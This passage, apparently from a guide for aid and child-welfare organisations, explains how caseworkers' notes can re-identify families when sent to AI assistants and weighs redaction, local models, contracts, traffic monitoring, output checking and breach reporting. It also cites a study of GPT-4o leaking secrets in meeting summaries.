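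A contractor reading chats in another country would not recognise the people in the note, which does not name the town. But Marta's account may include her agency's email address, and a later question in the same chat might mention the local court. Ordinary facts, when combined, can identify even a stranger. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and postcode were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later put the figure at about 63%.

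Marta can make the details vaguer as well as removing the names, but each change costs her something.

| Detail in the note | Vaguer version | What the assistant can no longer take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Twin boys, 7 | Two children of primary-school age | The boys' exact age, which affects how a bruise is likely to have happened |
| One uses a wheelchair | One has a physical disability | How much lifting and care the child needs |
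| School nurse phoned on 9 March | A professional reported an injury on day 2 | Very little, since the order of events survives |
| Neighbour above the bakery heard shouting | A member of the public heard shouting on day 1 | How close the witness was |

Even the vaguer note may not hide the family. The town has about 1,400 children of primary-school age, counting seven school years. If one in a hundred has a physical disability, that makes 14 children. If half of those have a brother or sister at primary school, about seven families fit the note, and a neighbour who had heard the shouting could pick out the right one. If Marta left out the disability, hundreds of families would fit, but the disability may be central to whether the mother is coping.

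She can solve this by having the assistant suggest a structure for the report, or tidy a paragraph about the order of events, and writing the part about the boys' care herself. She could also label the children A and B, keep the key in the agency's own system and put the names back afterwards. She would have to check every label, because attributing the bruise to the wrong twin would be worse than having no draft.

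The note also shows why an organisation should not leave redaction entirely to software. A program can recognise a surname or a phone number by its form, but it would need information about the town to detect that only one pair of seven-year-old twin boys lives there.

### Local models, contracts and checks on traffic

If Marta's agency runs a model on its own computers, her note never reaches a provider, which removes the risks from human reviewers, training and stored chats described earlier. The agency then has to secure the system itself, install updates and decide how long to keep the logs. Colleagues with no part in the case may be able to read her chats. Smaller open models can be less capable. The agency would also lose much of the privacy benefit if it trained the model on its case files, because the model might memorize them.

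Under a contract that rules out training and storage, the provider should hold the text only while the model processes it. The organisation cannot inspect the provider's computers to confirm this, so it relies on audits and the threat of legal action. The detailed terms may still allow some storage, as they do by default for Anthropic's most capable models, and the provider may rely on other companies, as Notion relied on Fireworks AI. The contract also covers only the organisation's own account, so it does not protect text that a worker enters through a personal one.

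An organisation can try to catch those workers by monitoring what leaves its network. In the two Australian cases, monitoring caught one large spreadsheet in New South Wales but recorded only website visits in Victoria. Nobody knows how many uploads either system missed, so their catch rates are unknown. A worker who photographs a file with a phone bypasses both. A more thorough system that reads everything staff type also collects a second copy of clients' most private information.

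The last safeguard is to check what the assistant writes before anyone else sees it. In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues tested this on meeting summaries. In each invented meeting, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, along with matters everyone should know, before the colleague joins. The summary goes to all of them, so it should leave out the secret and include the rest. Marta could face the same problem if professionals at a case conference discussed which neighbour had called, and the mother then joined.

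Working alone, GPT-4o revealed the secret 23% of the time and left out something everyone should have received 12% of the time. Splitting the job among three copies of the model, with one listing what happened, one marking what was private and one writing the summary, cut leaks to 5% but raised omissions to 20%. The share of summaries with at least one of these faults hardly changed, at about 25%. The best arrangement kept the original transcript from the later copies and reduced that share to 17.5%. Asking a single copy to reason step by step cut leaks to 2%, but about a third of its summaries left out something everyone needed to know.

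GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably do better. The trade-off matters more than the exact rates, because a parent who does not receive the conditions for getting a child back is also harmed. The method also does not limit what staff send to the assistant, since every copy of the model works from the private discussion or from notes on it.

### The order of decisions

An organisation should first ask whether information about individuals needs to reach an assistant at all. A spreadsheet filter can find Daniel's missing addresses in a few seconds. Some valuable uses of AI in aid work don't require names. According to Devex's *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises*, the UN refugee agency used AI in Somalia to predict the arrival of people fleeing conflict and decide where to send staff and supplies. Its lead data scientist, Rebeca Moreno Jiménez, was at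 first reluctant to use such tools on people because of the agency's duty to protect their data.

If the task needs information about people, the next step is to reduce it. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Ethical AI use and decision making in humanitarian work* (2026) asks aid workers whether anonymised or aggregate figures would do, and whether exposure could endanger anyone. Daniel could send income bands instead of exact incomes, and leave out the medical notes unless they affect the ranking. This comes before the choice of tool because, whatever the provider does, a leak cannot expose data that Daniel never uploaded.

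The choice of tool then depends on what information remains. Public assistants are suitable only for text that would harm nobody if it became public. For identifiable records, the organisation needs either a model on its own computers or a contract that rules out training on the data, keeps storage short and lists the subcontractors. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy advises staff to assume there is no such agreement unless they know of one. There may be no suitable assistant for a survivor's file or the address of a refuge.

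Somebody has to check the assistant's draft, and the organisation should decide who before the work begins. A signature is not enough, because a team manager in Victoria approved the faulty court report. The checker needs to know the case and compare each statement with the file, and the organisation should subtract that time from any time the assistant saves. If nobody has time to check the draft, the organisation should not use it. A record of what staff sent and what came back helps the checker, and later helps the organisation identify anyone affected by a mistake.

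Finally, the organisation should decide whom it will tell if something goes wrong. That includes the provider, which may be able to delete the text, and usually the regulator, but staff have to report the mistake first. The UN warns its staff that unauthorised disclosure may count as misconduct. That may deter some staff from pasting in other people's information, but it also gives anyone who has already done so a reason to keep quiet, and the longer they wait, the less likely deletion is to help. An organisation can punish deliberate misuse and still promise that staff who report an honest mistake at once will not lose their jobs over it.

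The organisation also needs a safe way to reach the people concerned. A standard breach letter would be dangerous for Nadia if she still shared an address with her partner, who might open it and learn that she had asked for help. The organisation should ask her for a safe way to contact her when it first opens her file.
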